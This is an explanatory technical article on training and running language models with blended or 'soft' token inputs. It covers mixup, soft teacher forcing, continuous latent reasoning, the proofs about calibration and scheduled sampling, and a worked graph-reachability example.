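# Training language models on mixed or soft token inputs, and what it does to their behaviour

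## What a soft token is and the ways of making one

A soft token is an input to a language model that blends several words, or pieces of words, into a single vector. Language models ordinarily take in text as a series of discrete pieces, with one vector for each, but researchers have tried feeding them blends for two different reasons. Some use blends only during training, hoping that the model will generalise better or make fewer overconfident predictions, and then run it on ordinary text. This practice comes largely from image classification, where *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on averages of pairs of pictures. Others have the model reason in vectors instead of written words, hoping that one vector can represent several possible next steps at once. The worry is that people can't read a chain of vectors as they can read written reasoning.

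### How a language model takes in text

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of *tokens*, such as whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, a small 2019 model still used in experiments, has 50,257. The *embedding matrix* $E$ is a table that gives each token $v$ its own vector $e_v$, a list of $d$ numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). Training sets these numbers along with the model's other parameters.

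The vectors for a stretch of text pass through a stack of layers. The last layer produces a vector for every position, the hidden state $h$, and an output layer turns $h$ into one score per token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the highest scores. To write text, the system picks one token, either the likeliest (greedy decoding) or a random draw from $p$. It then appends that token's embedding to the input and runs the network again. A token entered this way, as its single embedding vector, is a *hard token*. The next input leaves out the rest of the distribution, though the network can still use its stored activations from earlier positions.

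Training works differently. Under *teacher forcing* the model receives the true text throughout, whatever it would have written itself, and learns to predict each token from the true tokens before it. For a question $q$ and a response $y_1, \dots, y_N$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

A mask stops each position from using later ones, so the network can score every position in parallel in a single pass. But the model trains only on true preceding tokens, whereas in use it continues from its own output, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. *Scheduled sampling* addresses it by replacing some of the true tokens with the model's own predictions during training.

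In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. For example, to find the price of three £4 tickets with £2 off the total, it first writes that the tickets cost £12, then subtracts £2. Each written step is fed back in as input, so later steps can build on it. But the steps are written in hard tokens, so the system has to choose a single token at each position.

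### The soft token as a weighted average

A soft token skips that choice. It averages the embeddings of all the tokens, each weighted by a probability:

$$e_{\text{soft}} = E\,p = \sum_{v} p(v)\, e_v, \qquad p(v) \ge 0, \quad \sum_v p(v) = 1$$

A soft token is a weighted average of token embeddings, $Ep$, where $E$ has one column per token and $p$ is a probability vector over the vocabulary. A hard token is the special case in which $p$ puts all its weight on one token $v$, written $\delta_v$. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the embeddings, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) uses this correspondence between probability vectors and points in the hull. *Stream of Belief* (2026) builds its inputs by the same formula and notes that they can go straight into a model, with no extra learned component to translate them.

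Take a vocabulary of three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings: *tea* at (1, 1), *coffee* at (5, 1) and *water* at (1, 5). With weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the soft token is

$$0.6\,(1,1) + 0.3\,(5,1) + 0.1\,(1,5) = (2.2,\ 1.4).$$

The convex hull of the three embeddings is the triangle they form, including its edges. The soft token lies inside it, nearest to *tea*. Halving the temperature squares the weights before they are rescaled to sum to 1, which moves the point closer to *tea*, to about (1.78, 1.09). Many implementations keep only the few most likely tokens. If only *tea* and *coffee* are kept, their weights become two thirds and one third, and the point moves to the edge between them, at about (2.33, 1).

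Because multiplication by a matrix is linear, blending two embeddings gives the same vector as blending the two distributions first and embedding the result:

$$\alpha\, E p + (1-\alpha)\, E q = E\,\big(\alpha p + (1-\alpha) q\big)$$

The right-hand side is a soft token, because a weighted average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution. Mixing soft tokens with each other or with hard tokens therefore always produces a point in the hull.

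Turning the distribution into a vector loses information, however. Suppose we add a fourth token, *milk*, at (5, 5). The weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 still give (2.2, 1.4), but so do 0.7 for *tea*, 0.2 for *coffee*, 0 for *water* and 0.1 for *milk*. The weights must satisfy $d+1$ equations, one for each coordinate and one for their sum. If the vocabulary has more than $d+1$ tokens, those equations don't determine the weights uniquely. A mixture over GPT-2's full vocabulary has 50,257 weights and only 769 equations. Because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, infinitely many other distributions produce the same vector as any full mixture in such a model.

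Soft tokens in real use are often barely mixed. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured the entropy of the mixing weights, a standard gauge of how spread out a distribution is, while unmodified models reasoned with soft tokens. The entropy averaged 0.10 nats in Qwen2-1.5B and 0.18 in the larger QwQ-32B. For comparison, the 0.6/0.3/0.1 example has an entropy of about 0.90 nats, while a value of 0.18 corresponds to two tokens weighted at roughly 96% and 4%. The standard deviations exceeded the averages, so the typical step was probably close to a hard token and a minority were well mixed.

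The linear identity also holds only at the embedding layer. Everything above that layer is nonlinear, and the output for a blended input need not be the blend of the separate outputs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, justify their method by an approximation that treats the two as equal:

$$\sum_t p(t)\, P(\text{answer} \mid t) \;\approx\; P\Big(\text{answer} \,\Big|\, \sum_t p(t)\, t\Big)$$

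The approximation is exact if the answer's probability depends linearly on the input token, which isn't guaranteed. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) tested the equivalent assumption in four diffusion language models, which fill in many blank positions at once instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the output was closer to a multiplicative combination, which averages log probabilities, than to the plain average. For the model LLaDA, the output's divergence was 0.041 from the multiplicative combination and 0.210 from the plain average. A multiplicative combination suppresses any continuation that one well-weighted candidate makes very unlikely, so it favours continuations that the candidates agree on. Unlike plain soft tokens, the vectors tested also blended in the embedding for a blank and were held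 to a fixed length. The length was fixed because averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens them. For example, an equal blend of two perpendicular embeddings of the same length is only 71% as long as either one.

### Four mixing operations, and added noise

The first of the four operations blends two training examples. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019), in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*, carried it over from images to text under the name wordMixup. For sentences $a$ and $b$ with class labels $y_a$ and $y_b$, at each position $t$:

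$$\tilde e_t = \lambda\, e_{a_t} + (1-\lambda)\, e_{b_t}, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda\, y_a + (1-\lambda)\, y_b$$

The ratio $\lambda$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1. If a blend is 70% a favourable film review and 30% a hostile one, the target is 70% favourable and 30% hostile. The shorter sentence is padded with zeros, so the vectors for the longer one's extra words are only scaled down. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes versions of mixup that pass both examples through part of the network and average the internal vectors, so the result is no longer a soft token.

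A second operation stays within one example and blends each true token $s_i$ with the model's prediction for that same position:

$$\tilde e_i = (1-\alpha)\, e_{s_i} + \alpha\, E\, p(\cdot \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Soft Teacher Forcing trains models this way. Suppose that *coffee* is the true token, the prediction is the 0.6/0.3/0.1 distribution from before, and $\alpha$ is one half. The input is then (3.6, 1.2), the embedding of a distribution with 0.3 on *tea*, 0.65 on *coffee* and 0.05 on *water*.

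Dropping the true token altogether gives the third operation, which feeds back the predicted distribution as it stands:

$$\tilde e_t = E\, p_{t-1}$$

Soft Thinking feeds the model weighted averages of token embeddings when it runs, in place of written reasoning. *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) had already used such averages in training, with a sharpened softmax that leaves most of the weight on the top-scoring token. Picking only the top token lets no useful gradient through. The paper used a weighted average instead because it changes smoothly with the scores, so training can trace a later error back to the prediction that caused it.

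Hidden-state feedback, the fourth operation, bypasses the vocabulary:

$$\tilde e_t = h_{t-1}$$

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which uses the last layer's hidden state, $h$, directly as the next input. $h$ can lie outside the convex hull of the token embeddings. In the drinks example, it could be (−3, 8), which no weighting of the tokens produces. Zhang, He and colleagues add that language models above about seven billion parameters typically use separate matrices for input and output, so their hidden states and embeddings occupy different spaces, and a hidden state makes a poor input without retraining.

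Hidden-state feedback has room for much more information than a discrete token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a discrete token at about 15 bits, enough to pick one item from some 32,000, and a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers at 40,960 bits. These figures measure storage capacity, not how much of it a network can use.

Random noise also moves an input away from its hard token, but without mixing anything in. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, add to each embedding in a training sequence a vector $\epsilon$ of random numbers between −1 and 1, scaled by the sequence length $L$ and the embedding dimension $d$:

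$$\tilde e_i = e_{s_i} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\, \epsilon_i$$

With $\alpha = 5$, a hundred tokens and 4,096 dimensions, no coordinate moves by more than 0.008. The noise shifts the input in an arbitrary direction, whereas a blend moves it towards another token or example. The target doesn't change, and the result can fall outside the hull. Even such small noise can have large effects. When the team fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset, adding noise raised its win rate against a reference model from 29.8% to 64.7%, as judged by GPT-4. The answers also grew longer, and such judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, though the team argues that length alone cannot explain the gain. Any experiment that credits an improvement to the content of a blend therefore needs a comparison with noise alone. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) combines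 the two methods, feeding back the predicted distribution with Gaussian noise added, because its form of training needs randomness for exploration.

### When the blending happens, and what the target is

It is more useful to group these methods by whether they use blends during training, when the model runs, or both than by their formulas. If a method uses blends only in training, the finished model reads and writes ordinary text, and anyone can inspect its reasoning as before. If the model uses blends when it runs, part of its reasoning is no longer text. If it uses them only then, it also has to process inputs unlike any it was trained on.

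Methods also differ in whether the target is a blend. In wordMixup it is, so the network is trained to give a 70/30 output for a 70/30 input. Soft Teacher Forcing blends the input but keeps the one true next token as the target, which trains the network to recover a definite answer from an indefinite context. Label smoothing, an older technique, keeps the input hard and moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026), each reasoning vector aggregates the embeddings of several tokens, and the model learns to predict all of those tokens.

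| Method | What goes in | Used in training | Used when running | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wordMixup, Guo and colleagues | Two examples | Yes | No | Blend of two labels |
| Soft Teacher Forcing, Fahes and colleagues | True token and prediction | Yes | No, by default | True next token |
| Soft Thinking, Zhang and colleagues | Predicted distribution | No | Yes | None, as there is no training |
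| Coconut, Hao and colleagues | Last hidden state | Yes | Yes | The remaining written text |
| Noisy soft tokens, Butt and colleagues | Predicted distribution plus noise | Yes | Optional | Reward for the final answer |
| NEFTune, Jain and colleagues | True token plus noise | Yes | No | True next token |

### Measures of confidence, success and internal state

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions $n_m$ in its bin:

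$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions and five bins, two of which stay empty:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

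The weighted average is 0.104, and most of it comes from the top bin, where the model was overconfident. The figure depends on the binning. With ten bins, each including its upper edge, the same nine predictions give an error of about 0.18. A low error also doesn't mean the model is good. If seven in ten pictures show cats, a classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an error of zero.

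For reasoning tasks the common measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Given $n$ samples for a problem, $c$ of them correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.73. Two models with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@k at higher $k$. If one always fails on the same problems while the other sometimes solves each problem, extra samples help only the second.

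Two further tools look inside the network. The *logit lens* takes the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ from an intermediate layer $\ell$ and passes it through the model's output matrix $U$, as though it came from the last layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(U h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The result is a list of token probabilities at each depth, which shows researchers whether several candidates are still likely or one already has most of the probability. This method needs no training, but it assumes that intermediate layers encode tokens in roughly the same way as the last one. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect some property from the activations, for example which of two routes through a problem the model is following. A probe can detect properties that the output matrix would miss, but its success shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

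## Proofs about what training on mixed inputs optimises

Blending the inputs during training changes which parameters give the lowest loss. Mixup roughly adds a penalty on how steeply the model's output varies between training examples, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input and, under some conditions, better calibrated. With scheduled sampling, the model with the lowest loss may no longer be the one that matches the data.

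### Mixup as a penalty on steep responses

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, derived this penalty in two steps. The first removes the blended labels. Cross-entropy loss is linear in the target, so a 70/30 label costs the same as a hard label that belongs to the first example 70% of the time and to the second 30% of the time. Each example $x_i$ can therefore keep its own label $y_i$, while its input moves part of the way towards another example $x'$, chosen at random:

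$$x_i + s\,(x' - x_i)$$

If the mixing ratio $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the step $s$ averages one third. The average is below one half because an example's label gets more weight when that example makes up more of the blend.

The second step is a Taylor expansion in $s$. Take two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and let $f(x)$ be the model's score and $g_i = 1/(1+e^{-f(x_i)})$ its probability for class 1. Then

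$$L_{\text{mix}} \approx L + R_1 + R_2 + R_3$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\bar x$ is the average input and

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s]}{n}\sum_i (g_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar x - x_i)$$

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{2n}\sum_i g_i(1-g_i)\;\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^\top (x'-x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

$R_1$ multiplies the prediction error by the slope of the score towards the average input. $R_2$ penalises the squared slope in the directions of other examples, and is weighted most heavily where the model is undecided. $R_3$ depends on the score's curvature, so it is zero for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear.

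A small case shows how good the approximation is. Put one example of class 1 at $x=1$ and one of class 0 at $x=-1$, with score $f(x) = wx$ and a uniform mixing ratio:

| Weight $w$ | Ordinary loss | Second-order approximation | Exact mixup loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.436 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.276 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.089 | 0.276 |

The ordinary loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty. The exact mixup loss is lowest at $w \approx 3.5$, where the model gives each training example's label a probability of about 97%. No model can get it below 0.25 here, because the blended labels are uncertain. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) proves that the mixup loss has a non-zero minimum for balanced training sets. The approximation lacks this minimum and, like the ordinary loss, falls towards zero as $w$ grows.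 Zhang and colleagues found it close to the exact loss when they trained a logistic regression and a two-layer network on a simple two-dimensional dataset. In the case above, it is accurate when the model is uncertain and poor when the model is confident, because a step of one third is too large for the approximation when the score is steep.

*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) expands the loss around a different point. It proves that mixup is equivalent to shrinking every input and label towards its average, then adding random noise with a mean of zero. When the mixing ratio is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shrinkage is a quarter, so in a balanced two-class problem the labels 0 and 1 become 0.125 and 0.875, which is a form of label smoothing. Unlike the noise in NEFTune, mixup's noise affects both the input and the label, and the noise in the two is correlated.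 The model also trains on shrunken inputs but normally runs on full-sized ones. Applying the same shrinkage at test time improved accuracy and calibration in the team's experiments.

### Small adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. For a change of length at most $\eta$, the worst-case loss on one example is, to second order,

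$$\ell + \eta\,|g-y|\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g(1-g)\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2.$$

These are the same ingredients as in $R_1$ and $R_2$: the prediction error times the slope, and the squared slope weighted by indecision. Zhang and colleagues prove that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as this worst-case loss, averaged over the examples, for perturbations of length

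$$\eta_i = \mathbb{E}[s]\;\big|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),\, x_i)\big|\;\min_j \lVert x_j\rVert.$$

A low mixup loss therefore guarantees a low loss under small attacks, as far as the approximation holds. In the two-point case with $w=2$, the protected distance is one third. An attacker who moves each point that far towards the boundary raises the ordinary loss from 0.127 to 0.234, which is still below the mixup loss of 0.320.

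The guarantee can be weak, because the cosine may be tiny. In a small ReLU network trained on 100 random points, the smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training. With a uniform ratio, 0.06 protects against changes of only about 2% of the shortest input's length. Some points had cosines above 0.8, which gave them much more protection. The theorem explains resistance to attacks that take a single step along the gradient. The paper leaves open whether mixup helps against stronger attacks that take many steps.

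The paper also bounds overfitting. For linear models on centred data, mixup penalises weights only along directions in which the data vary, so the bound depends on the number of those directions rather than the full input dimension. But the penalty's coefficient is the average of $s^2/(1-s)^2$, which is infinite when the mixing ratio is uniformly distributed, so this form of the penalty applies only if the distribution favours even blends more strongly.

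### When blends contradict the data

Mixup can also teach the wrong answer on the original examples. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, labelled class 1, class 2 and class 1. An equal blend of the outer points lands on the middle point but is labelled class 1. If every blend is nearly equal, two ninths of the random pairs put class 1 there, and one ninth (the middle point paired with itself) put class 2 there. The best smooth model then gives the middle point a two-thirds chance of being class 1.

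The team trained a small network on these points, drawing $\lambda$ from a Beta$(a,a)$ distribution, which is uniform at $a=1$ and concentrates around one half as $a$ grows. The network classified the middle point correctly at $a=1$, where its probability of class 1 was 0.156, but incorrectly at $a=32$ and $a=128$, where the probability was 0.603 and 0.650.

The problem disappears if no example lies on a line with another example and one from a different class. The best mixup model then provably still classifies every original example correctly. Real images seem to satisfy this condition well enough. On three standard datasets, a network trained almost entirely on midpoints came within 1% of ordinary training accuracy. For linear models whose random Gaussian inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples, mixup and ordinary training very probably learn weight vectors that point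 in the same direction. The two models then make the same decisions and can differ only in the length of the vector, which sets the model's confidence.

### The calibration theorem

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, prove their main result for two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, centred at $y\mu$. Taking the variance in each direction as 1, the classifier estimates $\mu$ from $n$ examples and computes its confidence from the estimate:

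$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad P(y=+1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\mu^\top x}}$$

The confidence formula would be exactly right if $\hat\mu$ equalled $\mu$. But estimation error adds about $d/n$ to the squared length of $\hat\mu$, which makes the scores too large. When the model states certain log odds, the true log odds are smaller:

$$\text{true log odds} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d/n} \times \text{stated log odds}$$

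Mixup counteracts this by shrinking $\hat\mu$. Each blended input is multiplied by its blended label, and the products of one example's input with another's label nearly cancel out over all pairs. What remains is $\hat\mu$ times the average of $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, which is two thirds for a uniform ratio. The table shows the effect for $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$, on inputs to which the ordinary classifier gives 95%:

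| $d/n$ | Ordinary confidence | True chance of being right | Confidence with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 94.9% | 87.7% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 95% | 72.7% | 87.7% |

The theorem assumes that $d/n$ lies between two positive constants and that $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is bounded. Then, for large enough $d$ and $n$, some Beta distribution gives mixup a lower expected calibration error than ordinary training with high probability. A companion theorem, which covers the top row, shows that any fixed amount of mixup makes calibration worse if $d/n$ is close enough to zero, because there is almost no overconfidence to correct.

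In this model $d$ is also the number of parameters, so a larger $d/n$ means more capacity for the same data. More capacity leads to more overconfidence, which leaves mixup more to correct. A further theorem shows that, for a strong enough signal, introducing a small amount of mixup lowers the calibration error, and lowers it faster when $d/n$ is larger. But mixup can at most halve the log odds, because $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$ is never below one half. In the bottom row the log odds should be multiplied by one third, so even the strongest mixup would leave the classifier overconfident.

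The theorem guarantees only that some mixing distribution helps. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong-mixup setting in which an image classifier's calibration error rose from 3.34% to 14.03%. The classifier has far more parameters than training images, so a high ratio of parameters to data doesn't by itself stop mixup from worsening calibration.

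### Assumptions that fail for text and transformers

The robustness theorem assumes two classes, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. This limitation is the easiest to address, because Carratino and colleagues' analysis covers many classes. The theorem also assumes that the model already classifies every training example correctly, which is harder to work around. A sentence classifier may meet this condition, but a next-token predictor can't, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents.

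The theorem for neural networks also requires that $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$ and that the curvature be zero. ReLU networks without bias terms satisfy both conditions, but transformers have attention, smooth activation functions and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size. Normalisation can remove the guarantee entirely. If the output doesn't depend on the input vector's length, the gradient is perpendicular to the input, so the cosine of the angle between them is zero and the protected distance is also zero.

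We would learn little about attacks on text from even a perfect guarantee about small changes to vectors. An attacker who edits a sentence replaces one token with another, and the distance between the two tokens' embeddings is often much larger than the distances the theorem covers.

The calibration theorem assumes Gaussian clouds, independent examples and a classifier that only averages. The paper extends it to data that a nonlinear function generates from a hidden Gaussian vector, provided that the hidden vector can be approximately recovered. This extension suits images better than text, since a string of discrete tokens can't encode a continuous vector exactly. The ratio $d/n$ also has no clear counterpart in language models, because a transformer's parameters aren't input dimensions and neighbouring tokens aren't independent examples. It therefore can't be inferred from the fact that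 these models usually pretrain on more tokens than they have parameters and fine-tune on far fewer examples.

None of these proofs applies to Soft Thinking, which gives blended inputs at inference to a model trained only on hard tokens. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) points out that research on mixup's benefits had covered only models trained with mixup, and had not characterised how blending the inputs changes a pretrained model's output.

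### Why scheduled sampling has an improper objective

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* proposed training a model on true preceding tokens at first, then gradually replacing more of them with the model's own tokens. Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the resulting objective is *improper*, meaning that the true distribution need not minimise it, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

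The argument uses sequences of two tokens, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $P$ be the true distribution, $Q$ the model's and $\kappa$ the probability of keeping the true first token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}[P\,\Vert\,Q]$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and is zero only when they are equal. Up to a constant, scheduled sampling minimises

$$\text{KL}[P_{x_1}\Vert\, Q_{x_1}] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_{x_1}}\text{KL}[P_{x_2\mid z}\,\Vert\, Q_{x_2\mid z}] + (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_{x_1}}\text{KL}[P_{x_2}\Vert\, Q_{x_2\mid z}].$$

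The problem comes from the last term, which compares the model's prediction after $z$ with the overall frequency of second tokens, because a sampled $z$ carries no information about which true sequence the target came from.

Suppose that the data contain only AA and BB, equally often. A correct model picks the first token at random and then repeats it. When $\kappa = 0$, a model sample always replaces the first token as input. Whichever token is sampled, the training sequence is still equally likely to be AA or BB, so the best prediction for the second token is 50/50. A model trained this way generates AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, and half of its output never occurs in the data. The correct model has infinite loss on this objective, because it gives B zero probability after A, yet the target after a sampled A is B half the time.

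Keeping some true tokens reduces the error without removing it. The best probability of repeating the first token is

$$\kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{2} = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}.$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$ this is 75%, so a quarter of the model's output is still AB or BA. Huszár argues that on longer sequences the objective pushes a model towards memorising which tokens are common at each position and ignoring the tokens before it.

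How much this matters depends on how uncertain the next token is. If a question settles whether the answer is AA or BB, a well-trained model samples the right first token, so replacing the true token with the sampled one changes nothing. This may partly explain why scheduled sampling did well in image captioning, where the picture narrows down the text. Huszár guesses instead that it did well because training stopped before it converged. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts the objection, but notes that keeping the self-generated stretches short mitigates it and that scheduled sampling did make generated sequences more robust. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) describes a version for large language models, with a mixing factor that ranges from all true tokens to all generated ones.

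### What changes when the true token stays in the blend

Soft Teacher Forcing blends the model's prediction, weighted $\alpha$, with the true token, weighted $1-\alpha$. In the AA/BB case, the prediction for the first token is 50/50. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the blend is 75% A and 25% B when the true token is A, and the reverse when it is B. The two inputs differ, so a flexible enough network can tell them apart and predict the second token with certainty.

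Scheduled sampling with $\kappa = 0.5$ produces the same average input as the blend. When the true token is A, the network receives A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. But each draw is a hard token, and a quarter of the draws indicate the wrong sequence. The blend puts the same proportions into one vector that always identifies the true token. The best prediction is therefore 75% with scheduled sampling and 100% with the blend.

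The same holds for longer sequences. If the embeddings are distinct and $\alpha$ is fixed below 1, the true token's embedding can be recovered from the blend $\tilde e_i$ and the prediction $p_i$:

$$e_{s_i} = \frac{\tilde e_i - \alpha\, E\,p_i}{1-\alpha}$$

The prediction depends only on earlier true tokens, so the true tokens can be recovered one at a time, from left to right. The blended context therefore contains as much information as the original, and the true next-token distribution again minimises the loss. The formula fails at $\alpha = 1$, where both sequences give the same 50/50 input and the best second-token prediction returns to 50/50. The soft inputs that Goyal and colleagues use in place of true tokens have the same weakness, because the true token isn't mixed into them.

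Recovering the true token gets harder as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the blends are 55/45 and 45/55, only a tenth as far apart as the two embeddings, so the network's response must be about ten times as steep to separate them equally well, but mixup penalises steep responses. The argument also covers only the blended inputs. If $\alpha$ is always 0.5, the network never trains on pure A or pure B, the inputs it receives in ordinary use, so it can reach a perfect training loss whatever it predicts for them. Training on some unblended text as well fixes this problem.

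## Proofs about how much a mixed token can carry

If one vector can stand for several possible next steps, a model could follow all of them at once instead of choosing one and perhaps having to go back. The theoretical case for this idea rests mostly on a single problem, graph reachability, for which researchers have written down weights that make a small transformer search every branch in parallel. Another proof shows how training can produce similar behaviour in a simplified network. To search in parallel, the model needs vectors with enough dimensions to keep the branches apart.

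### A transformer that searches every branch

A directed graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way links (edges). In the reachability task, the model receives a list of edges, a starting vertex (the root) and two candidate destinations. It has to name the only candidate that can be reached from the root by following the edges.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a two-layer transformer can solve this task with hidden-state feedback, the operation that Coconut uses. Let $V_c$ be the set of vertices within $c$ steps of the root, and $u_v$ the embedding of vertex $v$. The central lemma states that, for suitable weights, the $c$-th continuous thought is

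$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v.$$

The embeddings all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so $t_c$ also has length 1. Its weights sum to $\sqrt{|V_c|}$ instead of 1, so it isn't strictly a soft token. It points in the same direction as the equal blend of the vertices in $V_c$ but is $\sqrt{|V_c|}$ times as long. Because the embeddings are perpendicular, the dot product of $t_c$ with $u_v$ gives the exact weight of $v$, so different mixtures can't produce the same vector.

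The proof is by induction. The thought $t_0$ is the root's own embedding, and each pass through the network turns $t_c$ into $t_{c+1}$ as follows:

- **First layer.** Each edge takes up three positions in the prompt: its source, its target and a marker that ends the edge. Attention heads copy the source and the target into separate blocks of the marker's vector, so that one position holds the whole edge.
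- **Second-layer attention.** The network compares the current thought with the source of every edge. The dot product is positive only if the source is already in $V_c$. Nearly all the attention therefore goes to edges that leave $V_c$, in equal shares, and the network adds their targets to the thought.
- **Second-layer filter.** The vertices now have unequal weights, and a little attention has leaked to irrelevant positions. A feed-forward network sets every weight above a small threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, and normalisation then restores the length to 1.

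To get an answer, the system appends a special marker, and the network adds both candidates' embeddings to the final thought at that position. The final thought already contained the reachable candidate, so that candidate now counts twice and gets the highest score. The same weights work for every graph up to a fixed size, as long as the number of steps is at least the graph's diameter $D$, the greatest distance from any vertex to another vertex reachable from it.

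### A six-vertex graph by hand

An example graph has the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4, 3→5 and 6→5, with vertex 1 as the root and vertices 5 and 6 as the candidates. No edge leads into 6, so the answer is 5.

| Thought | Vertices in it | Weights on vertices 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| $t_1$ | 1, 2, 3 | 0.577, 0.577, 0.577, 0, 0, 0 |
| $t_2$ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.447, 0.447, 0.447, 0.447, 0.447, 0 |

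In the step from $t_1$ to $t_2$, five edges start at vertices 1, 2 or 3, so each gets a fifth of the attention. Each edge adds 0.115 to its target, which is a fifth of $1/\sqrt{3}$, because the edge marker's normalised vector holds three embeddings. Vertices 2 and 3 rise to 0.693, vertex 4 gets 0.231 from its two edges, and vertex 5 gets 0.115. All five reached vertices pass the filter's threshold of $1/(4n)$, about 0.042 for six vertices, and rescaling gives each a weight of 0.447. At the answer marker, vertex 5 has a weight of 0.632 and every other vertex has 0.316. A third step would leave the thought unchanged, because no further vertices can be reached.

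A discrete search has to write either 2 or 3 after the root. If it writes 2, it can only continue to 4, a dead end, so it has to go back and try 3. From 3 it could still go to 4. A search that picks at random at each fork, without backtracking, reaches 5 one time in four. A model that could plan over the whole graph would write 3 and then 5, taking as few steps as the continuous search. The continuous model doesn't need to plan, because it only has to find the edges that leave the vertices it has already reached.

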